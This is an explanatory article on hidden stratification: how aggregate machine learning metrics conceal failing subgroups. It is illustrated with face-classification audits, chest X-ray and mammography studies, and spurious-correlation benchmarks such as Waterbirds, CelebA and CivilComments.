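# Hidden stratification and worst-group failure: what average machine learning metrics conceal

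## How an average hides a failing group

Hidden stratification occurs when a dataset or class contains unlabelled groups on which a machine learning model performs differently. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the phenomenon in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct kinds of tumour, and a model may recognise some far better than others.

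The difference is easy to miss because developers usually judge a model by an aggregate metric, a single score computed over all test inputs. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists accuracy, precision, recall and word error rate among the common ones. A model can score well on such a metric even if it gets most of the inputs in a small group wrong.

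In this literature, a group is any subset of inputs that someone considers together, such as scans from one hospital or questions in one dialect. Researchers also call a group a subgroup, subpopulation, stratum or slice. A group's prevalence is its share of all inputs. Its failure rate is the share of the group's inputs on which the model errs or misbehaves, for example by missing a tumour or giving a harmful answer. A group label records which group an input belongs to.

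### The weighted sum

Take a test set and divide it into k groups that do not overlap and together cover everything. (*SureMap* (2024), a paper on estimating the scores of many groups at once, starts from the same division.) Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the groups' prevalences and r₁, r₂ and so on for their failure rates. If the test set has N inputs, group 1 contains w₁N of them and produces w₁r₁N failures. Adding up the failures of all the groups and dividing by N gives the aggregate failure rate, p:

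p = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each group's failure rate is weighted by the group's prevalence. The equation is exact and holds for any metric that is a mean over inputs, including accuracy and average loss. For precision, which is a mean over only the inputs the model marked as positive, each group's weight is its share of those inputs.

A failure rate lies between 0 and 1, so a group of prevalence w adds between 0 and w to the aggregate failure rate. If developers take a model from failing on every input in that group to failing on none, and nothing else changes, the aggregate failure rate falls by w. A group that makes up one input in a thousand can therefore move the aggregate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

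There is also a limit that runs from the average to the group. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For a group with prevalence w and failure rate r this means wr ≤ p, and so

r ≤ p/w

If the average failure rate is p and a group makes up a fraction w of the data, the group's failure rate can be at most p/w. It reaches that limit when all the failures are in the group. When w is no larger than p, the limit is 1 or more, so the average doesn't rule out the model failing on every example in the group.

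Barocas and colleagues give an example with 100 test points, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system gets all of the 90 right and all of the 10 wrong, so its accuracy is 90% overall and zero on the smaller group. Here p and w are both 10%, so the cap is 100%, and the smaller group's error rate reaches it.

The same inequality appears as a lemma in statistics. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true answer a fixed share of the time. They imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected drop in blood pressure. The range might be right for 95% of patients on average and for 0% of patients under 25. By the cap, this can happen only if the under-25s are no more than 5% of the patients. A doctor who wants 95% for every group that makes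 up at least a tenth of the patients can get it by demanding 99.5% on average, because errors affecting 0.5% of all patients can affect at most 5% of such a group. This makes the intervals very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better if it has to protect every group of that size and may assume nothing about the distribution of the data.

The theorem concerns prediction intervals, but the lemma's arithmetic applies to any failure rate. If the average failure rate is at most w times r, then every group that makes up at least a fraction w of inputs has a failure rate of at most r. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 0.1% of inputs, the average must be at most 0.001%, or one failure in 100,000.

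### An example with two groups

Suppose group A makes up 99.9% of a system's inputs, and the system fails on 0.01% of them. Group B makes up the other 0.1%, and the system fails on 20% of them. Out of a million inputs, the system would fail on about 100 of the 999,000 from A and 200 of the 1,000 from B. That is about 300 failures in total, an aggregate failure rate of about 0.03%.

Two thirds of the failures occur in B. People whose inputs fall in B face a failure rate 2,000 times A's and nearly 700 times the aggregate rate. Fixing B completely would lower the aggregate rate from 0.03% to 0.01%, and if B failed every time, the aggregate rate would rise only to 0.11%.

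Someone who knew only the overall failure rate of 0.03% could still use the cap. The failure rate can be at most 0.3% for a group that makes up 10% of inputs, and at most 3% for a group that makes up 1%. For a group of B's size the limit is 30%, not far above the true 20%. If a group makes up 0.03% of inputs or less, the cap sets no limit, and the model could fail on every input in it.

The average can also improve while one group gets worse. Suppose a new version of the system halves A's failure rate to 0.005% while B's rises from 20% to 24%. The average failure rate falls from 0.030% to 0.029%, so developers who watch only that number will see a slight improvement.

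Errors that have a direction can offset one another in an average, unlike failures, which only add to a count. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) point out that a sample of survey answers generated by language models in place of human respondents can match a population's mean while being wrong for every group within it, because an overestimate in one group balances an underestimate in another. They advise researchers to report the worst group's performance beside the average.

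### Groups with labels

The options for addressing group B's failure depend on whether its inputs carry a group label. If they do, the failure stays hidden only because nobody has computed or published B's score. The remedy is to report a separate score for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation. Barocas and colleagues compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that clinical trial results be reported separately by race, gender and age.

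Worst-group accuracy reduces such a breakdown to one number, the lowest accuracy of any group on a stated list. In the two-group example, the aggregate accuracy is 99.97% and the worst-group accuracy is 80%.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups the evaluator lists. Splitting a group into parts can only lower worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the group's accuracy is an average over its parts and at least one part must be at or below that average. If every input is its own group, any model that makes a mistake has a worst-group accuracy of zero. A worst-group figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of groups and their sizes.

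The best-known disaggregated evaluation concerns face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify a photographed face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing face benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women: 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government set. The two researchers therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist assigned the final skin type labels. The error rates from their tests in 2017 were these:

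| Group | Share of benchmark | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

Multiplying each group's error rate by its share of the benchmark and adding the results gives 6.3% for Microsoft and 12.1% for IBM, matching their reported overall error rates. For Face++ the sum is 9.2%, but the reported rate is 10.0%, so its published figures are not quite consistent. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the benchmark but, by Buolamwini and Gebru's count, accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors.

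Scores by gender alone or by skin type alone would have shown only part of this. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% on women and 12.9% on darker-skinned people, but both figures average the 20.8% error rate on darker-skinned women with a much lower rate, on lighter-skinned women in the first case and darker-skinned men in the second. The aggregate also depends on who is in the benchmark. With IJB-A's mix of people and the same error rate in each group, Microsoft's aggregate error rate would have been about 2.2%.

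Poorer photographs from the African parliaments are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the South African photographs alone, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, although only 91 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned, so the zero error rates for lighter-skinned men and women rest on few people. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the study had led the three companies to address the disparities in their products.

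Researchers still find such gaps, and larger ones when they combine more attributes. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to classify gender on three public face datasets. They then formed groups by combining demographic attributes such as race and age with features of the photograph such as lighting, image quality and accessories. On the UTKFace dataset, ResNet-50 classified 92.34% of all images correctly but only 65.91% in the worst group, a gap of 26.43 percentage points. The smallest gap across the six pairings of network and dataset was 7.51 points. When they sorted the UTKFace images by one photographic feature at a time, ResNet-50's lowest accuracy was 86.59%, on the brightest images, so checking those features separately would not have revealed the group with 65.91% accuracy.

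The 65.91% figure is uncertain. Aslam and colleagues used a single random seed, and they do not state which combination of attributes made up the worst group or how many images it held. They excluded groups below a minimum size, but a score of 65.91% is possible with as few as 44 images, 29 of them classified correctly. If the group was about that size, getting four or five more images right or wrong would change the score by about ten points. The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be below its group's true accuracy. Similar results on the other datasets make it believable that some groups do much worse than the average, but the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

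Combining attributes can quickly leave few cases in each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) examines one dataset in which gender, age and race or ethnicity form 32 groups, 8 of which have fewer than ten cases. Larger, labelled test sets make it easier to evaluate subgroups. In 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which has more than 10,000 images according to Nature Asia's *Towards fairer human image datasets* (2025). Its purposes include testing how performance varies with the people in the picture, the camera and the lighting, according to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025).

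Reporting a single score is still common elsewhere. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper on the leaderboards that rank language models, argues that global metrics often obscure differences between subject areas, demographic groups and users' purposes. It proposes letting users set their own evaluation priorities and compare many models by those priorities.

### Groups without labels

If no label identifies B's inputs, nobody can compute B's score. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from the mixture of A and B. About ten will come from B, and about two of those will fail, along with about one input from A. The tester sees three failures in 10,000, and nothing in the data shows which of them came from B. This is called hidden stratification. The cap of p/w still applies to B, but a tester who does not know that B exists cannot know its prevalence either. The tester can conclude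 only that any group making up 0.1% of inputs fails at most about 30% of the time.

Labels for other attributes may not reveal the failing group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, points out that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata developers have. For example, a hospital might record every patient's age and sex while the model's errors occur mostly on images with an artefact from one scanner. Breaking the scores down by age and sex would then spread those errors across all the groups, and each group's score could look acceptable.

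Researchers can add labels for groups that a dataset leaves unlabelled. Buolamwini and Gebru added skin type labels to existing face benchmarks before building their own benchmark. Aslam and colleagues had no human annotations of lighting or image quality for two of their three datasets, so they estimated lighting from each image's brightness and quality from a standard measure of sharpness. Both teams had to suspect that an attribute mattered before they could label it.

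## Evidence from medical imaging

Some of the clearest measurements of hidden stratification come from medical imaging, because radiologists can re-examine the images and add labels that a dataset lacks. They can also say which failures would matter to patients.

### Collapsed lungs, hip fractures and limb X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. It was a standard image network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The dataset had no label for drains, so a radiologist added one to the pneumothorax cases in the test set.

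The researchers compared the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for cases with and without drains. The AUC is the probability that a diagnostic model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to earlier published results, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there was not.

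Cases with a drain dominated the overall score because they made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. If every AUC is calculated against the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by their shares of the cases. That average would be 0.91, so the reported 0.87 doesn't quite fit the other figures, though the discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the groups.

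Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated and are usually in little danger, but an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The likely reason is that it had learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. This is a spurious correlation, because the drain predicts the label in the training data but not for every group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that regulators could approve a similar model on its overall score alone.

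The same team re-examined a hip fracture model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, which had an AUC of 0.994. The model detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures overall, a measure called sensitivity. Its sensitivity was 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for the 38 fractures that the radiologist classed as subtle. At these rates, the model missed about 12 fractures, and about 7 of those were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. Both differences were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain, since one more missed subtle fracture would lower that group's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points.

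A failing group can also be large. MURA is a public collection of limb X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. A model trained on it had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with implanted hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which had a prevalence of 43%. Poor labels probably contributed. A radiologist's review of the images showed that only 60% of the degenerative cases had originally been labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures.

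Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think the MURA result is unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. They suspect that radiologists often leave it out of their reports for the same reason, which would explain the poor labels. The AUC gap between collapsed lungs with and without drains is much more dangerous, although it was smaller (0.17) than the gap between hardware and degenerative disease (0.22).

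### Underdiagnosis by sex, age, race and insurance

Other researchers have compared groups that hospital records already identify. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public datasets (MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the NIH) and on a combined set of 707,626 images. The models predicted several diseases and a "no finding" label, which means the X-ray shows no disease. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of diseased cases that a model labels "no finding". A clinic that used such a model to decide whom to see first would put these patients at the back of the queue.

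On MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the datasets with race and insurance records, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The gaps were often wider for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

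Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert and the combined set, but on ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 did. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this partly to small numbers, since the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses that its doctors are studying, so its patients may be less varied.

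Groups with higher underdiagnosis rates generally had lower overdiagnosis rates, meaning that the models were less likely to report disease in healthy members of those groups. The models were therefore more likely to predict "healthy" for these groups, rather than simply making more errors of every kind.

### Why the rates differ

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reported error rates by race for similar models and tested whether the gaps could be explained by differences between the racial groups in age and in how common each disease is. The researchers resampled the test images so that the groups were the same size and matched on age and disease. The table gives the error rates on the original and balanced test sets. "Wrongly cleared" scans show disease but received the "no finding" label. Pleural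 effusion is fluid around the lung.

| Error | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly cleared, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Wrongly cleared, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Effusion missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16% → 15% | 16% → 18% | 21% → 20% |
| Effusion missed, CheXpert | 23% → 22% | 22% → 20% | 29% → 28% |

Balancing the test set removed most of the racial gap in wrongly cleared scans, but the gap in missed effusions between Black and White patients stayed at about five or six percentage points.

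The mix of diseases may explain why balancing helped with wrongly cleared scans. The underdiagnosis rate is calculated only from scans that show disease, so having fewer sick patients doesn't automatically raise a group's rate, but those patients may have diseases that are harder to detect. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of White patients' scans show an effusion, compared with 16% of Black patients' scans. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that wrongly cleared patients were less likely than other sick patients to have an effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion. A group with fewer effusions could therefore have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if the model detected each disease equally well in every group.

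Label errors are another possible cause. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for all groups. The reports may also reflect underdiagnosis by doctors. Balancing the test set can't correct for this, because if doctors missed more disease in one group, the missed cases would still be labeled healthy.

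Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other dataset and found much the same gaps. They took this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets caused the gaps, because the two training sets differed considerably. However, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were labelled with the same software, so a shared labelling error could produce the same pattern. The resampling results show that differences between patients account for much of the "no finding" gap, but they don't establish the cause of the effusion gap.

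*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a systematic review, attributed 38% of the instances of bias it recorded to unrepresentative data, 21% to algorithm design and 19% to labelling errors. These percentages show how often studies mention each source of bias, not how much each contributes to performance gaps between groups.

Whatever the cause, a hospital with patients like those in MIMIC-CXR would still see the original rates if it used one cut-off score for everyone, and a quarter of Black patients' scans with disease would be labelled "no finding". Setting a separate cut-off for each group could even out the rates, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several problems with this. Small groups provide too little data to set a cut-off accurately, the number of cut-offs grows exponentially as attributes are combined, and equalising both kinds of error may require making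 the model worse for some patients.

AUC can hide such gaps entirely. For effusion on MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was 0.91 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients, even though the model missed a larger share of effusions in Black patients and raised fewer false alarms for them. The model ranked images about equally well within each group, but the shared cut-off fell at a different point in each group's scores.

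### Foundation models

More recent studies have tested foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with their written reports, without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert test images, its AUC was between 0.917 and 0.938 for three conditions, and overall it performed as well as or better than three board-certified radiologists. Its missed diagnoses differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did. With only 666 images, the test set has few sick patients in groups such as Black women, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

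Similar patterns appeared in larger datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly cleared sick women aged 18 to 40 more often than sick women over 80, by around 20 percentage points. On PadChest, a Spanish dataset, the analysis covered 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well overall. Miss rates differed by more than 5 points between men and women for 31 of these findings, and by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40 for 45 of them. Some of these comparisons rest on few cases. The largest gap between men and women, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images.

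In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) built disease detectors on a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They scored each detector by its sensitivity minus its false alarm rate. Compared with the detector's average across groups, the score for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women, and the score for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. Differences in age and disease can't easily explain these gaps, because the researchers balanced the test set as in their earlier work. An ordinary network trained directly on CheXpert performed better overall and had smaller gaps. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the foundation model may be unsafe for clinical use.

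### A commercial model with no significant gaps

Not every model fails on collapsed lungs without drains. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product that detects 124 findings on chest X-rays. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled the test set of 2,557 X-ray studies. The model's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which the lung collapses and the organs in the middle of the chest shift.

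The researchers then looked at four groups: patients without a drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients X-rayed lying down or half upright. They used a non-inferiority test to check whether the model's AUC in each group could plausibly be more than 0.05, their chosen margin, below its overall AUC. The model passed in every group for both kinds of pneumothorax. For simple pneumothorax without a drain, its AUC was 0.986, slightly above the overall AUC. The lowest was 0.968, for patients who were not upright.

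Seah and colleagues think the model did well because its training data had labels for drains and many other findings. Upright position was the only one of the four attributes without a training label, and it produced the largest drop. They call this circumstantial evidence, since a collapsed lung is also harder to see when a patient is lying down.

The developer, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, another author, declared no competing interests. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so the results may not hold at other hospitals. Only 65 cases of simple pneumothorax had no drain. The team didn't test performance by sex, age or race, and they had no age or sex data for the 43% of cases that came from MIMIC-CXR. They compared other groups only by AUC, which can be equal across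 groups even when miss rates differ. The study is good evidence that a model can avoid relying on chest drains, but it doesn't address the underdiagnosis that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured.

A later study of the same product did find a weak group. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model could find breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous catheters (lines into large veins) and judge whether each was in the right place. Seven of its nine authors had declared ties to Annalise.ai in the pneumothorax study. The model detected all three devices with an AUC above 0.99, but its AUCs for judging their position were lower, between 0.86 and 0.92.

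The model performed worst on PICCs, thin catheters that doctors insert through a vein in the arm. The AUC for recognising a badly positioned PICC was 0.79, compared with 0.87 for lines inserted through the neck. At the product's standard cut-off, the model missed 9 of 23 badly positioned PICCs and 7 of 32 badly positioned neck lines. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, and Tang and colleagues describe the result only as potential hidden stratification. They suggest that PICCs are harder to see because they are thinner, and that the training data included too few examples with tips far from the heart.

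The model also missed ten badly positioned breathing tubes, and all ten patients had another tube or a scope in the oesophagus. Such patients may be another group in which the model does worse, but Tang and colleagues did not report how often it succeeded in them.

### Mammography

In breast imaging, some of the largest performance gaps are between kinds of abnormality. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained a model to classify small patches of mammograms as normal or potentially abnormal. The images came from four Emory University hospitals in the United States. On 13,390 test patches from 5,404 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.975 and a sensitivity of 92.7%.

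Sensitivity was 81.0% for architectural distortion, a pattern in which breast tissue is pulled out of shape, compared with between 93% and 95% for masses, asymmetries and calcifications. Architectural distortion appeared in about 7% of the abnormal patches but, at these rates, accounted for about a sixth of those the model missed. After adjusting for race, age, breast density and other features, Woo and colleagues still found that architectural distortion multiplied the odds of a miss by about 2.6.

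False alarms were more common in dense breasts, which contain less fat. The odds of a false alarm were 3.9 times as high in the densest category as in the least dense.

Before adjustment, Black patients appeared to have fewer missed abnormalities than White patients, but the difference was no longer significant after accounting for other features. Patients in the "other" racial category still had slightly fewer misses than White patients, with a p-value at the 0.05 threshold. Neither race nor age significantly predicted false alarms after adjustment. Breast density varies with both race and age, so a comparison by either alone can pick up the effect of density.

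The "abnormal" patches in this study are regions that a radiologist marked for follow-up, and most were not cancer. Only 175 of the test patches came from confirmed cancers, and the model's sensitivity on these was 93.8%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The failures on architectural distortion are therefore mostly missed referrals for further examination. These failures could still matter, since 19 of the 579 test patches with architectural distortion were cancers.

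### Whether fairness fixes work at other hospitals

Developers can train a model to reduce gaps between known groups, but the improvement may not last when the model moves to another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks and groups defined by age, race, sex, and sex and race together. Some models used standard training, and others used methods that give more weight to poorly represented groups or remove information about group membership from the model's internal features.

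With standard training, the gaps between groups reached 30 percentage points. Miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several of the corrective methods closed this gap on MIMIC-CXR test images with little loss of AUC. However, equalising the error rates for "no finding" made the models' predicted probabilities less accurate for some groups relative to others and lowered precision.

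Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals without retraining them. Models with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and its gap at the new hospitals. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, which means that models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was negative for five of the combinations and weakly positive for another three.

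A model that was fair where its developers tested it may therefore not be fair to another hospital's patients. A more useful guide is how much information about patients' demographics the model's internal features contain. Yang and colleagues found that the models with the least were often the fairest at new hospitals.

Overall performance can also drop at a new site, even if the best models remain the best. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that specificity fell by as much as 24% at outside hospitals. Specificity is the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears. Sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of the outside tests. The review recommends that hospitals test a model locally before using it on patients.

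### Subgroup reporting to regulators

The same review counts 691 medical devices using AI or machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by late 2023, most of them for radiology. In 2022, the pathology guidelines *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* called evaluating performance on subsets an important requirement for FDA approval. They advise developers to mark relevant subsets of their test data, such as patients with particular medical characteristics, demographic groups and images from different scanners. ChestX-ray14 records age and sex, but a breakdown by these could still have missed the pneumothorax model's failure on untreated patients.

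## Spurious-correlation benchmarks and worst-group accuracy

Spurious correlations like the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs are hard to study on hospital data because researchers can't control which patients have a drain. Researchers often use benchmarks with a known misleading feature instead. Four common ones are Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

Each benchmark has a label for the model to predict and a feature correlated with that label. Each group is one combination of a label value and a feature value.

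| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation words | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |
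| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | 16, overlapping | 269,038 | 1,003 toxic comments mentioning other religions |

### How researchers built them

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, give the resulting counts:

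| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly, but it would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

Unlike the training set, the test set shows half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. Sagawa and colleagues report an average that weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. The background-only program would get 50% of the test images right, but its reported average would be 95%.

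In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the correlation between gender and blond hair arose without any editing of the images. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. A model that never predicted blond hair for a man would therefore lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often used negation when they wrote contradictions, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" predict the contradiction label. A model that relies on these words tends to misclassify pairs in which the second sentence contains "never" but follows from the first.

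CivilComments is a set of online comments with 16 groups, made up of the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and white. Jo and colleagues count 31% of the training comments that mention Black people as labeled toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians, so a model could learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. One comment can mention several identities, so the groups overlap and their failures do not add up to the total. The cap of p/w still holds for each group.

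### Scores after standard training

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. They used the standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over the training data. They trained to convergence, when the models fitted that data almost perfectly. The table shows their results beside the ERM scores that Jo and colleagues reported in 2026 for the same two networks.

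| Benchmark | Average, 2019 | Worst group, 2019 | Average, 2026 | Worst group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.3% | 62.6% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | – | – |
| CivilComments | – | – | 92.1% | 58.6% |

In the 2019 CelebA results, the average error rate was 5.2% and the worst group's error rate was 58.9%. If the test images have a similar mix of groups to the training images, the worst group must be blond men. Blond women make up 14% of the training images, so at most 37% of them could be misclassified without pushing the average above 5.2%. The two groups without blond hair are larger, so their maximum possible error rates are lower still. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the images, so an error rate of 58.9% among them adds about half a percentage point to the average.

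These gaps appeared only on new examples. In 2019, the models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group.

Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on how long training lasts. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the Waterbirds images, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 95% and zero that a classifier that used only the background would get. After full training, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

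The 2019 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Training methods designed for the worst group reach about 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The 2026 scores for standard training show that the gap persists for ResNet-50 and BERT, but they do not cover the much newer and larger frontier models that companies now deploy.

### What the benchmarks leave out

These benchmarks have few groups, and the researchers knew the groups before they trained any models. In the pneumothorax study, by contrast, a radiologist first had to notice that some patients had no chest drain. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA uses groups defined only by hair colour and gender, so it could miss a failure on blond women who wear glasses.

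Each benchmark also tests one kind of correlation, and in Waterbirds the researchers chose its strength. Real images can contain many misleading features at once, some of them weak. A method that stops a model relying on backgrounds may not stop it relying on a feature that nobody has identified.

Developers of a real system would also lack Waterbirds' balanced validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

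Finally, Jo and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains mislabelled examples. In a group of 56 training images, each wrong label affects nearly 2% of the images. A wrong test label counts against a model that recognises the bird correctly. The CivilComments labels come from thresholding toxicity scores at 0.5, so comments near the threshold could reasonably carry either label.

### Accuracy on the line

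Waterbirds shows that a strong spurious correlation can produce a large gap, but not how often such correlations matter in unedited data. One finding suggested that they rarely do. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data from the same source as their training data are usually also more accurate on data from elsewhere. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line" because plotting each model's accuracy on the second kind of data against its accuracy on the first gives points close to a straight line. The plots use the probit scale, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%.

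If models got their accuracy on familiar data largely from features that mislead elsewhere, the more accurate models should do worse on new data. The upward line therefore seemed to be evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon. It also suggested simply choosing the model that does best on the data at hand. The chest X-ray models that Yang and colleagues moved between hospitals fit this pattern for AUC but not for fairness.

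Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, found that the relationship between a model's accuracy on the original data and on new data is curved when the new data contains the same groups in different proportions. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, including Waterbirds, with about 90% majority and 10% minority examples, then tested them on an even mix. Minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy formed a curve. The curve was more pronounced in the three datasets with a spurious correlation, and strengthening the correlation in controlled experiments bent it further. In some parts of the curve, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy.

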